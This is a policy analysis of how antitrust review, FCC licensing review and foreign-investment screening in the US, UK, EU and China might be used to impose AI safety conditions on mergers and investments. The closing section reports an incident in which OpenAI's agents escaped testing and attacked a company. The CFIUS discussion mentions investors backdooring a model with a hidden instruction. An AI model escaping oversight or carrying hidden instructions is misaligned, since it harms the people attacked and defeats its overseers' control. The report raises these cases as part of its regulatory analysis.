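The parties to a large merger in the United States have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait thirty days before closing. Congress created this system in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 so that the agencies could find illegal mergers before they happened. If the agency that takes the case wants to investigate further, it sends a "second request" for documents, which normally stops the deal until thirty days after both sides have complied. Only about 3 percent of notified deals drew a second request between 2001 and 2020, according to research cited in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

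After investigating, the agency can drop the case, negotiate a remedy or sue. It can't block the merger without a court order. Suppose two AI developers want to merge and the agency asks them to let an outside evaluator test every new model. If they refuse, the agency has to persuade a judge that the merger may substantially lessen competition, and their refusal is no evidence of that. The agency has leverage only if it has a plausible competition case, or if the companies can't wait while it builds one.

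The need to win in court also makes it harder to use merger law for political ends. During President Trump's first term, the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, which owned CNN, a network that Trump often criticised. The two companies did not compete directly, and the department sued instead of seeking promises about their conduct. Aquila and Yuh recall that people in the market thought the suit unusually aggressive, and the department lost at trial.

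The FTC used to have a second route, in which it asked a federal court to halt a merger temporarily and then tried the case before its own administrative judge. A law firm's alert on Mondaq explains that the court's decision on the temporary halt usually settled the matter, because the losing side either gave up or appealed. In December 2025 the FTC instead asked a federal court to permanently block the German company Henkel's purchase of A-Paint. WilmerHale's *The FTC's Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026) calls this a notable departure from past practice. The FTC won in August 2026, according to ION Analytics, and it now challenges mergers only in federal court.

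Fortes (2026) adds in *Slaughter ruling, Ferguson move narrow US FTC, DOJ merger differences* that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* reduced the FTC's independence. The FTC and DOJ are now more alike than they have been in decades. A president who wanted something from a merging AI company might find the FTC more willing to help than before, but a judge would still have to find harm to competition.

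Merging companies can also propose a remedy directly to the judge. In a speech on this practice, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, cited a 2022 case in which the chief executive of Penguin Random House promised that parts of the merged company would keep bidding against each other for books. The court called this an "unenforceable promise" and blocked the merger. A promise to keep testing AI models would meet the same objection unless someone outside the company could check and enforce it. Courts have been more receptive when a company also offers to sell assets. In 2025 a judge let the mattress maker Tempur Sealy buy a large retailer after it offered to sell some stores and reserve showroom space for rivals for five years.

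The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also look for harm to competition, but they can prohibit a merger themselves. The company then has to persuade a court to overturn the decision, which gives these authorities more bargaining power than the American agencies. The Commission takes 25 working days for an initial review and usually at least 90 more for a full investigation, and the parties may not close the deal in the meantime. In Britain, companies generally don't have to notify the CMA of a merger, but it can review a deal even after closing. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a position paper from ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, reports that the CMA investigated six AI partnerships, investments and group hirings as possible mergers between 2023 and 2025 and imposed no conditions on any of them.

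British law lets a minister intervene in a merger on certain public interest grounds other than competition, such as media plurality, and add a new ground with Parliament's approval. In 2008 the government added financial stability so that Lloyds TSB could buy the struggling bank HBOS. It could add AI safety in the same way, which would give ministers a legal basis for attaching safety conditions to a merger without a new Act of Parliament.

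### The ruling on the US filing form

The American agencies depend heavily on the notification form for what they can learn in the first thirty days. The form changed little between 1978 and 2025. In 2023 the FTC proposed 34 new categories of information, and in October 2024 it adopted about 20. Several would have been useful in AI deals, including supply relationships between the parties, minority owners, and defence or intelligence contracts. If a cloud-computing company bought a developer that already rented its chips, for example, the filing would have had to describe that relationship.

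The FTC estimated that the new form would take 105 hours on average, compared with 37 for the old one. Only about three in every hundred filings normally lead to a second request. Business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule. By statute, the FTC may ask only for information that is "necessary and appropriate" for deciding whether a merger may break antitrust law. The judge held that the rule's benefits therefore had to reasonably outweigh its costs, and that the FTC had not substantiated its claims that the form would catch illegal mergers and save its staff time. He also found the rule arbitrary, partly because the FTC had not properly explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives.

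An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, so companies can use the old form again. In May the court paused the FTC's appeal until the end of 2026. The agencies are considering a new rule and hope to propose it by then, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Seeks to Pause HSR Form Appeal Amid New Rulemaking Review* (2026). The FTC still considers the old form insufficient for reviewing modern mergers.

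A question about safety testing would be hard to add to any version of the form, because the answer would have to help the agencies judge a merger's effect on competition, and most of the companies answering would have nothing to do with frontier AI. Second requests are more flexible because the agency writes them for a particular deal. An agency investigating two developers could ask for internal documents comparing their safety testing, as long as the documents helped show how the two compete.

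### The public interest test

The FCC reviews a merger if it transfers control of communications licences. SpaceX, which develops AI models and also runs a satellite network, needs such licences, while a company that only trains and sells models does not. The merging companies apply for consent, and the FCC publishes the application and invites objections. It aims to decide within 180 days, but this deadline is informal.

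*Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the FCC's order on the merger of the film company Skydance with Paramount, sets out the agency's test for approving such deals. The FCC first checks whether the deal complies with the Communications Act and its own rules. It then asks whether the deal could harm the public interest by frustrating the aims of the Act, and whether the benefits outweigh any harm. It can impose conditions to reduce a harm or to make sure the companies deliver a promised benefit. If it still has serious doubts, it must send the application to a hearing, the step that ended Standard General's bid for Tegna.

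The FCC considers competition too, but more broadly than the Justice Department, which reviews the same mergers separately. FCC chairman Brendan Carr (2026) told members of Congress that the main aims of the Act also include diversity, localism and advanced services for all Americans.

The burden of proof makes this test especially powerful. A competition agency has to show a court that a merger is harmful, whereas companies before the FCC have to show the agency that their merger is beneficial. A company can therefore strengthen its application by offering something extra, even if it has little to do with the merger.

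The FCC has used this power to control when a company may release a product. In 2001 it approved the merger of AOL and Time Warner on the condition that AOL make its instant messaging work with other services before releasing an advanced version with streaming video. A safety condition could similarly require an outside evaluation before a company releases a model. However, the AOL condition concerned competitors' access to a network, which is much closer to the FCC's usual work than testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

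### What the FCC obtained in 2025

Carr warned companies that he might block their deals if they kept diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that he considered "invidious", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verizon wins FCC approval for $9.6-billion Frontier acquisition* (2025). In February 2025 he told Verizon to stop promoting DEI in its corporate values and training. Verizon agreed in a letter in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Ends DEI Programs as FCC Reviews $9.6B Frontier Deal* (2025). Three more companies made similar promises by the end of the year.

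| Deal | What the company conceded | When the FCC approved |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon buys Frontier Communications | Removes DEI from its website, training and hiring; changes its supplier programme; drops some hiring goals | 16 May 2025, one day after Verizon's letter |
| T-Mobile buys UScellular's wireless business and, through a joint venture, the fibre company Metronet | Similar changes to its DEI policies | July 2025, the same month as the promises |
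| Skydance merges with Paramount, which owns CBS | No DEI programmes; an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS News; a commitment to varied viewpoints | 24 July 2025, two days after the written promises |
| AT&T buys spectrum licences from UScellular | Ends its DEI programmes | December 2025, with the promise as part of the approval |

The dates alone do not prove that the concessions led to the approvals. The 180-day target for Verizon's deal had just passed, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $20 Billion Verizon–Frontier Merger* suggests that the FCC may have finalised its decision earlier that week. But Carr had made his threat in advance, and Aquila and Yuh report that the FCC expressly relied on AT&T's commitments when it found that AT&T's deal served the public interest.

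The promises had no evident connection with competition. In Verizon's case, the FCC found that the merger was unlikely to harm competition. Carr defends his approach by citing the agency's equal employment rules and the first section of the Communications Act, which gives the FCC the job of making communications available without discrimination by race or sex. These give the demands some legal basis, at least where a company's diversity programme actually discriminates. The same section also mentions national defence and "safety of life and property", so a future FCC could make a similar argument for AI safety, though it would still have to explain how the merger was related to the danger.

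The Skydance order shows that the FCC can apply its own limits selectively. Unions asked the FCC to require minimum staffing at CBS stations, and independent programmers wanted guaranteed space on Paramount's streaming services. The FCC refused both requests, holding that the unions were only speculating about job cuts and that industry-wide questions belonged in rulemaking. It also said the First Amendment prevented it from requiring a minimum amount of union-made content. Yet it counted Skydance's commitment to "viewpoint diversity" and unbiased reporting as a benefit of the merger.

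The FCC welcomed the promises but described its approval in a footnote as "not conditional", while the campaign group Public Knowledge calls the same promises "unprecedented merger conditions". If a promise is not a condition, the FCC may struggle to punish a company for breaking it, and critics may struggle to challenge it in court. A safety promise in this form would be quick to obtain but might have little effect once the deal had closed.

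The Skydance promises are also the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because they concern the content of news. Commissioner Anna Gomez voted against the merger, which the FCC approved two to one. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she accused the agency of pressing Paramount to settle a baseless private lawsuit that President Trump had brought over CBS's journalism.

During the FCC's review of Skydance's merger with Paramount, a rival bidder, Project Rise Partners, argued that using AI in local newsrooms could flood the public with unreliable reporting, and that Skydance had given no assurance about accuracy. Skydance replied that the technology would make the business more efficient. The FCC approved the merger without a condition on the use of AI. A rival bidder has an interest in delay, so a regulator would have to treat its safety objections with some suspicion,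 though they might still be right.

A concession to one regulator can put a company in conflict with another. California's utilities regulator reviewed the Verizon deal separately and has its own policy on supplier diversity. Verizon had to argue in testimony there that the changes it had promised Carr were consistent with California law. An AI developer that dropped a safety programme to please a federal agency could have the same problem in a state that requires the programme.

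Merger contracts may add to the pressure to accept such demands. Buyers usually promise sellers a certain level of effort to win approval, but lawyers wrote these clauses with remedies such as the sale of a business in mind. Aquila and Yuh think it is unclear whether the clauses also oblige a buyer to change its policies across the whole company. If a regulator demanded outside testing of all the buyer's models, a buyer that refused might lose the deal and face a lawsuit from the seller.

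### When a safety harm is also a competition harm

Competition authorities can take safety into account if companies compete on it, because merger law protects competition over quality as well as price. Suppose two developers sell models to hospitals and banks, and each customer pays $1 million a year. If the first developer has a serious security failure, it loses 30 customers, 20 of them to the second developer. A testing programme that costs $15 million and prevents the failure is worth buying, because it saves $30 million. After a merger, the 20 customers who would have switched stay with the combined company. The failure now costs it only $10 million, so the testing programme no longer pays for itself.

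To win on this theory, an agency would need to prove that customers notice differences in safety and act on them, that the merging developers are close rivals on safety, and that other developers would not replace the lost competition. Internal emails about matching a rival's safeguards would be strong evidence.

The states and DirecTV made a comparable argument when they sued over Nexstar's purchase of Tegna. According to Elmer, Rosenblum and colleagues, the plaintiffs alleged that Nexstar would combine newsrooms, leaving fewer independent sources of local news and reducing the quality of the product. But viewers experience the quality of local news directly, while much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people who never bought it. A hospital will pay for a model that keeps patients' data secure, but it has little commercial reason to pay more for one that refuses to help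 a stranger design a pathogen. Some customers would prefer a model that refuses less often. The theory therefore suits data security and reliability much better than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

Even a successful case might not produce a safety condition. The agency would most likely ask the court to block the merger. Blocking it would preserve whatever reasons the two developers already had to test their models, but would not require either of them to do more.

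### Whether antitrust law discourages cooperation on safety

Competition can also make AI less safe if developers release models early for fear that a rival will do so first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that developers could reduce this danger by cooperating, but that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter them. Cooperation could include testing each other's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power for safety research, or agreeing to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold.

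Joint testing and agreements to pause carry very different legal risks. Joint testing resembles ordinary research cooperation, which can benefit consumers. An agreement to pause restricts what competitors produce, and antitrust law is generally strict about such agreements. A safety motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this justification. A developer could argue that a short pause on one dangerous model is different, but a cautious lawyer would hesitate to rely on that argument.

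There is some evidence that developers worry that cooperating on safety could violate antitrust law. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law permits. However, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, has an agreement to share safety information. Antitrust law has evidently not prevented these milder kinds of cooperation. Felstead accepts that the fears may be unfounded but thinks even the possibility of a case can deter companies. Such deterrence seems most plausible for an agreement to pause, which would also cost developers the most revenue.

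OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. If OpenAI kept this promise through an agreement with the rival, it could face a cartel investigation. If it merged with the rival instead, competition agencies would review the merger and might object.

A regulator can avoid the cartel problem by imposing a delay itself, because a merged company that has to wait for an outside evaluation before releasing a model has made no agreement with a competitor. But its rivals can still release theirs, so a condition on one merger cannot do what an industry-wide pause would. Felstead's preferred solutions are legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing, and clearer guidance from regulators, both of which would help developers that never merge.

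### Delay and small AI companies

ACT argues that slow merger review particularly harms small AI companies. When investors in a venture-backed start-up cash out, they do so through an acquisition more than 90 percent of the time, and an AI product can become outdated within months. ACT cites figures from the law firm Dechert showing that significant American merger investigations took 12.3 months on average in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. In December 2025 the data company Verisk abandoned its purchase of the software firm AccuLynx because the FTC had not finished its review in time.

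The mechanism is plausible, since a start-up that is running out of money cannot easily wait. But ACT's members want to sell their companies quickly, and its evidence about AI is thin. The 12.3-month average covers only significant investigations, which few mergers face. ACT's main examples of harm include a cancer-testing company and two business travel agencies. It complains that the travel agencies' process lasted more than a year, but the CMA opened its review in June 2024 and cleared the deal the following March, six months before the companies completed it. ACT's clearest AI example is the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai, which the European Commission cleared in about two months. ACT also lists several AI acquisitions that went ahead, such as the data company Databricks' purchase of Neon.

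A thirty-day safety evaluation would add little time to a merger investigation that already lasts a year, because the evaluators could work while the agency examined the merger. But it could double the wait for a deal that would otherwise clear in thirty days, as most purchases of small companies do. An authority could avoid much of this delay by asking for an evaluation only when the target is a frontier developer or the deal would give the buyer control of a frontier model.

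## Foreign investment screening

A deal with a foreign buyer or investor may face a separate national security review. In the United States, this review is conducted by CFIUS, a committee of nine departments and White House offices chaired by the Treasury. Companies that settle with CFIUS often accept outside audits, duties to report security failures, and limits on who can access their technology. These terms are much closer to AI safety conditions than those competition authorities usually ask for. But CFIUS can act only on risks that arise from the deal, which in practice means risks from the foreign investor.

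### How CFIUS reviews a deal

CFIUS can review any acquisition that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It can also review smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of land near military sites. An American frontier developer with millions of users probably holds enough personal data to qualify. If a foreign government's investment fund wanted to buy 30 percent of such a developer and take a seat on its board, it could not easily avoid review by arguing that 30 percent falls short of control.

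CFIUS generally has no jurisdiction over a passive investment, such as a small stake with no vote, no board seat and no access to unpublished technical information. In the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), President Trump promised to keep welcoming such investments from all foreign persons. He also said he would seek stronger powers over "greenfield" projects, in which a foreign company builds a new business in the United States instead of buying one. Under current powers, a foreign developer that opens its own American laboratory may never face CFIUS review.

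Most filings are voluntary. The main exceptions are certain investments in critical technologies and large purchases in sensitive businesses by investors in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. The fund would be such an investor. The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36, according to its annual report, published in August 2026.

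A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs longer, it opens an investigation of up to another 45 days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. It can clear the deal, negotiate or impose security conditions, or refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The process can take up to 120 days, but companies often restart it by withdrawing their notice and filing again. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices from 2025 and refiled 51 of those 61, in most cases to get more time to consider the terms CFIUS had proposed.

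The president can block a deal or order a sale only if he finds that there is credible evidence the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security, and that other laws do not give him adequate power to deal with the threat. Courts cannot review these findings, but since *Ralls* the company has had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

Once CFIUS clears a deal, the parties get a *safe harbour*, meaning that the government will not normally review the deal again. CFIUS can still reopen the deal if the parties misled it about something material or materially breached their security agreement, so it keeps some of the leverage that most authorities lose at closing. A deal that nobody notified to CFIUS stays open to review indefinitely. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential cases of this kind, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings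 for nine.

### What companies agree to

A *mitigation agreement* is a contract with the government that lets a foreign investment proceed under security conditions. CFIUS lists the kinds of terms it used in 2025, and several would need little rewriting for an AI developer.

| Existing term | Possible version for a frontier developer | Link to the foreign investor |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised people may reach certain technology | The investor's staff can't access unreleased model weights, and the developer logs every copy | Strong |
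| Separate computer networks, with some facilities only in the United States | Weights stay on an isolated American network | Strong |
| Government non-objection before data moves | The same for moving weights to a data centre abroad | Strong |
| Security committee and a security officer or director whom the government approves | A committee that controls access to weights and can delay a release | Strong for access, weaker for releases |
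| Independent audits and outside monitors | Outside evaluators test each model for dangerous capabilities | Weak, unless the investor makes the danger worse |
| Reports of actual or suspected violations | Reports of stolen weights and of models escaping control | Strong for theft, weak for accidents |

Protecting model weights is the safety obligation that best fits foreign investment screening. A foreign government that owned 30 percent of a developer might ask for a copy of its best model. CFIUS has long experience of keeping investors away from source code and trade secrets. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights, whereas a mitigation agreement could specify the protection and let officials inspect it.

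Requiring evaluations is harder to justify. CFIUS could require tests of whether the investor had tampered with a model, for example by inserting a hidden instruction that makes it help foreign spies. But the investment doesn't affect the risk that an ordinary customer could misuse the model, unless it gives the developer a reason to test less carefully.

CFIUS does not often impose such agreements. It attached mitigation measures or conditions to 25 of the 207 notices from 2025, but cleared only 15 of these deals under a formal mitigation agreement. In two other cases, the parties abandoned their deal and then signed an agreement to address the remaining risks. In five, the Treasury set conditions that applied until the parties had fully withdrawn. The rest involved temporary measures while CFIUS was still considering the deal. Therefore, only the 15 cleared deals, about 7 percent of notices,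 were foreign investments that went ahead under lasting conditions.

That percentage is slightly misleading because it counts some deals more than once. Companies refiled 37 notices within 2025, so the 207 notices represent roughly 170 deals, and about 9 percent of those ended in a formal agreement. Companies abandoned seven more deals after CFIUS found no adequate terms or the companies rejected the terms it offered.

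### Monitoring and penalties

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. It assigns at least two agencies to each new agreement, normally the Treasury and one with relevant expertise. The agencies can demand records, inspect buildings, interview staff and speak regularly with outside monitors and the company's security officers. No authority that reviewed OpenAI's restructuring obtained powers like these.

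The agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. If no company was visited twice, the 2025 visits covered about one in six of the companies they oversee. The law firm Pillsbury attributes the decline partly to lapses in government funding. A visit every few years may be enough to check that a factory has kept its locks and access lists, but it would be of little use for a developer that releases several frontier models a year. An AI agreement would therefore need monitors who stay inside the company.

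CFIUS reported no fines for 2025. Pillsbury cautions that the committee may have imposed some without disclosing them, while A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* concludes that CFIUS does not appear to have imposed any. CFIUS issued two formal findings that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing. Its staff also found breaches of security agreements, but many breaches lead only to a correction or a warning letter.

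The largest penalty that CFIUS lists on its website is $60 million, which T-Mobile agreed to pay in 2024. T-Mobile, whose parent is the German company Deutsche Telekom, had signed a security agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with Sprint. Between August 2020 and June 2021, it failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and was slow to report some of the incidents. CFIUS concluded that this had harmed national security. A developer that let someone steal its weights and then delayed telling the government would commit much the same kind of breach.

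The fine equaled about seven hours of T-Mobile's revenue. CFIUS can impose much larger penalties, because the maximum for breaching an agreement can reach the value of the whole transaction. The threat of such a penalty would seriously deter a foreign fund that had paid $50 billion for its stake in a developer, if the fund believed CFIUS would carry it out, but CFIUS's record so far gives the fund little reason to believe that.

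In another case from 2024, a company had agreed to have a security director and a security committee on its board. Its majority shareholders then arranged the removal of all the independent directors, which left the director's post vacant and the committee defunct. CFIUS fined the company $8.5 million. If a developer's safety committee lost its members this way in the week of a major release, the release could go ahead without the committee's review, and a fine months later would not fix that. A better agreement would bar the release while the committee had no members.

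CFIUS can also require a company to sell its investment. In a third case from 2024, the parties had failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when their deal closed, which might have given the foreign owner access to them. The parties accepted an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the foreign owner agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary. For an investor that wants access to a frontier model, losing the investment is likely to matter more than the penalty.

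### The policy against open-ended agreements

In February 2025 Trump told CFIUS to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. He added that agreements in general should require concrete actions that a company can finish within a specific time, instead of permanent and expensive obligations. The White House cited investor certainty and government efficiency.

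This instruction favours structural conditions over behavioural ones. A developer could comply by building an isolated network for its weights within twelve months, or by selling a subsidiary. The instruction would be harder to reconcile with a duty to let outsiders test every new model, because that duty lasts as long as the company releases models. Officials could reduce the conflict by giving the duty an end date or limiting it to the next three frontier models, but the danger might well continue after the duty ends.

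The policy has not yet changed the number of agreements CFIUS ends or monitors by much. CFIUS ended 23 in 2025, and A&O Shearman notes that it had ended 25 the year before. The number it was monitoring fell only from 242 to 234.

Trump also approved one of the most open-ended arrangements in the history of CFIUS. In January 2025 President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel for about $15 billion. Trump ordered a new review and in June allowed the purchase, provided that the companies signed a national security agreement. The agreement gave the government a *golden share*, a single special share that has no end date and carries vetoes but no ordinary ownership stake.

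US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, close certain plants early or cut the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest by 2028. The government also appoints a director. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that the president would use the government's golden share to block it.

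A golden share in a frontier developer could require the company to get government consent before releasing a model above a set danger threshold or moving its weights abroad. The OpenAI memorandum gives California's attorney general 21 days' notice of major changes but no veto. A golden share would solve this problem by putting a veto in the company's charter, so the government could refuse consent and the company would have to go to court to challenge the refusal.

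But the US Steel vetoes mostly protect jobs and investment, and several are only loosely related to any danger a Japanese owner might pose to the country. A president with a similar share in an AI company could use it to delay a dangerous model or stop the company from refusing military work. The agreement would have to define the grounds for a veto narrowly, and even then a court might be reluctant to second-guess a president who cited national security.

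### Jupiter Systems

Until 2026 nobody knew how a court would respond if a foreign owner ignored an order to sell. The test case concerns Jupiter Systems, a Californian company whose equipment shows many video feeds on a wall of screens. Its customers include the US military and operators of critical infrastructure. The Chinese company Suirui bought it on 28 February 2020 without notifying CFIUS.

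CFIUS asked for a filing in March 2024 and received one in October. It was concerned that someone could compromise Jupiter's products to steal data or disable critical systems. According to the Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), the companies rejected the safeguards that CFIUS proposed and stopped engaging with it. On 8 July 2025 Trump prohibited the purchase and gave Suirui 120 days to sell. The order also immediately restricted Suirui's access to Jupiter's source code, technical information, computer systems and American buildings (Paul, Weiss, 2026).

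CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026. Six days after the deadline passed, the Justice Department filed its first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under a statute that dates from 1988. On 26 May a federal judge put Jupiter under the control of a receiver, an independent manager who answers to the court, until the case ends.

The judge rejected the government's argument that the companies could not raise a due process defence, but decided that they had received a fair process. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) explains that CFIUS had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence to the companies and given them a chance to reply. The companies appealed within days, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order* (2026).

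The receivership is the most useful part of the case for AI deals, because a receiver can cut off an uncooperative owner's access on the first day, whereas a fine leaves that owner in charge. A mitigation agreement could name in advance who would take control of the model weights after a serious breach.

Enforcement in this case was slow, however. More than two years passed between the first request for a filing and the appointment of the receiver, by which time Suirui had owned Jupiter for over six years. Jupiter's customers can replace their equipment, but if a foreign owner had copied a frontier model in the first week, a later sale of the company would not recover the copy. The power to unwind an old deal is therefore a poor substitute for protecting the weights before the deal closes.

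### China's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus

In April 2026, China used a similar power against an American buyer, Meta, which had bought Manus for about $2 billion the previous December. Manus makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as market research and writing code. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing and Wuhan in 2022. Manus attracted worldwide attention when it launched in March 2025, and that summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations.

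Chinese officials began investigating almost immediately. In March they barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal.

The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) infers the decision's legal basis from the office that issued it, which administers China's 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment. These rules cover purchases that give a foreign buyer control of a business in fields such as important information technology and "key technologies". Officials can review a deal even if nobody notified them of it, and then clear it, attach conditions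 or prohibit it. A full review can take 105 business days, or longer in special circumstances.

China also considered using its controls on exporting technology and data, but those do not give officials the power to reverse a sale. Competition law does give them that power, but O'Melveny points out that the competition authority would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. Under the security rules, officials did not need such evidence or have to publish their reasons. An American company in the same position would at least have had a right to see the unclassified evidence.

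The order also reached a company formally based in Singapore. It referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity, apparently so that officials could look past the corporate structure. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that Chinese regulators ask where a company's technology, staff and data come from. The formal penalties for ignoring an order include damage to a company's credit record, which Meta could probably have tolerated, but the founders' inability to leave China must have been much harder to ignore.

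Meta complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of the product, while Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August a group of Manus's former investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, paid Meta $2 billion for the company. The American firm Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026).

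ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus also told some users it would delete data they had created since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase. By early September, Manus was operating independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

The Manus sale took less than four months to reverse, while Suirui still owned Jupiter more than ten months after Trump's order. But Meta's engineers had already had months to learn how Manus worked, and reselling the company could not erase anything they had learned.

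Nothing China has published connects the order with safety testing. Zhou thinks officials wanted to keep technology, data and skilled people out of American hands and to discourage other start-ups from moving abroad to escape review. If officials had been worried about unsafe agents, they could have approved the purchase on condition that Meta test them. The case shows how strong this power can be when a government uses it for economic and strategic rivalry. It may also make foreign investors more willing to accept conditions in future. O'Melveny now suggests that they consider approaching Chinese officials before closing.

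### Britain and the European Union

Unlike the American law, Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 also applies to domestic buyers. Anyone who buys more than 25 percent of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government first. A purchase that closes without the required approval is legally void. A British pension fund buying 30 percent of a British AI developer might well have to notify, whereas CFIUS would have no role if an American fund bought the same stake in an American developer.

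The 2021 regulations defined the AI field quite narrowly. They covered companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A general-purpose model that can find flaws in software arguably falls under cyber security, but its developer might dispute that. The government can still call in a deal outside the compulsory fields, normally for up to five years after closing, if it reasonably suspects a security risk.

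The call-in power extends to assets such as software and designs. In 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Ministers could therefore review a licence to use a developer's model weights, even if no shares changed hands.

When ministers approve a deal with conditions, a company that breaks them can face a fine of up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison. For a company with $30 billion of revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1.33 billion needed to deter a breach in the earlier example.

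The European Union leaves the final decision on each investment to the member state concerned. Under a 2019 regulation, member states share information about foreign investments, and the European Commission can give non-binding opinions. In December 2025 the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a revised regulation that requires every member state to have a screening system covering certain sensitive fields, including AI. It also extends screening to investors based in the EU but controlled by someone outside it.

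The revised regulation will make it harder for a foreign buyer to choose the European country with the weakest screening, but whether it applies still depends on where the investor comes from. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral and became its largest shareholder. An investment like that would fall outside the regulation, however dangerous Mistral's models were. For investments the regulation does cover, the test is whether they threaten security or public order, so a member state that wanted to require outside evaluations would face much the same difficulty as CFIUS.

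### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. The deal is the clearest example of an investment with terms on responsible AI, but it did not go through any of these systems. CFIUS had no jurisdiction because an American company was buying a minority stake in a foreign one. The American government still had leverage because G42's plans depended on advanced chips that Microsoft could not send to the United Arab Emirates without export licences.

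American officials were also worried about G42's links with China. Before Microsoft invested, G42 agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Microsoft and G42 then signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. In it they committed to high standards for developing and using AI securely and responsibly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

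Smith later said that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking the agreement and enforce them through arbitration in London. This meant that an American agency would not have to try to fine a company in Abu Dhabi. But it also made Microsoft the main enforcer. Because Microsoft had invested in G42 and wanted it as a cloud customer, it had a reason to overlook a breach that would be expensive or embarrassing for both companies.

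The companies did not publish the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether "responsible" development meant testing models before release or only following Microsoft's general policies. There is also no public record of a penalty. The agreement shows that a government can get AI terms into an investment deal, but gives little evidence that those terms changed how anyone built a model.

The best feature of the deal between Microsoft and G42 was that Microsoft had to keep applying to the government for licences to send newer chips to the Emirates. It received more licences in 2025. A regulator who suspected that G42 was ignoring its promises could have refused the next licence without having to prove a breach in court.

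### Domestic investors and accidents

Much of AI risk lies outside these laws. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from testing and attacked the company. OpenAI has large foreign shareholders, including Japan's SoftBank, but there is no public evidence that any of them contributed to the escape, and the attack could have happened even if all of OpenAI's investors had been American.

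CFIUS could not easily have prevented this. It has no transaction to review if a developer raises money only from Americans, and a developer that raises money abroad can argue that its testing was just as careless before the foreign investment. The difficulty is greater if the matter reaches the president, who has to find that the foreign investor itself might do something harmful, not just that an employee might forget to isolate a test server.

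A determined administration might stretch the law, which lets the president and CFIUS consider any factor they think appropriate. Officials could argue that a foreign fund would press the developer to release models faster, or would want to run them in its own country with weaker safeguards. Both are possible, and evidence such as an aggressive release schedule in the investment contract would make the argument credible. A developer that needed the money quickly would probably accept thirty days of outside testing rather than contest the requirement.

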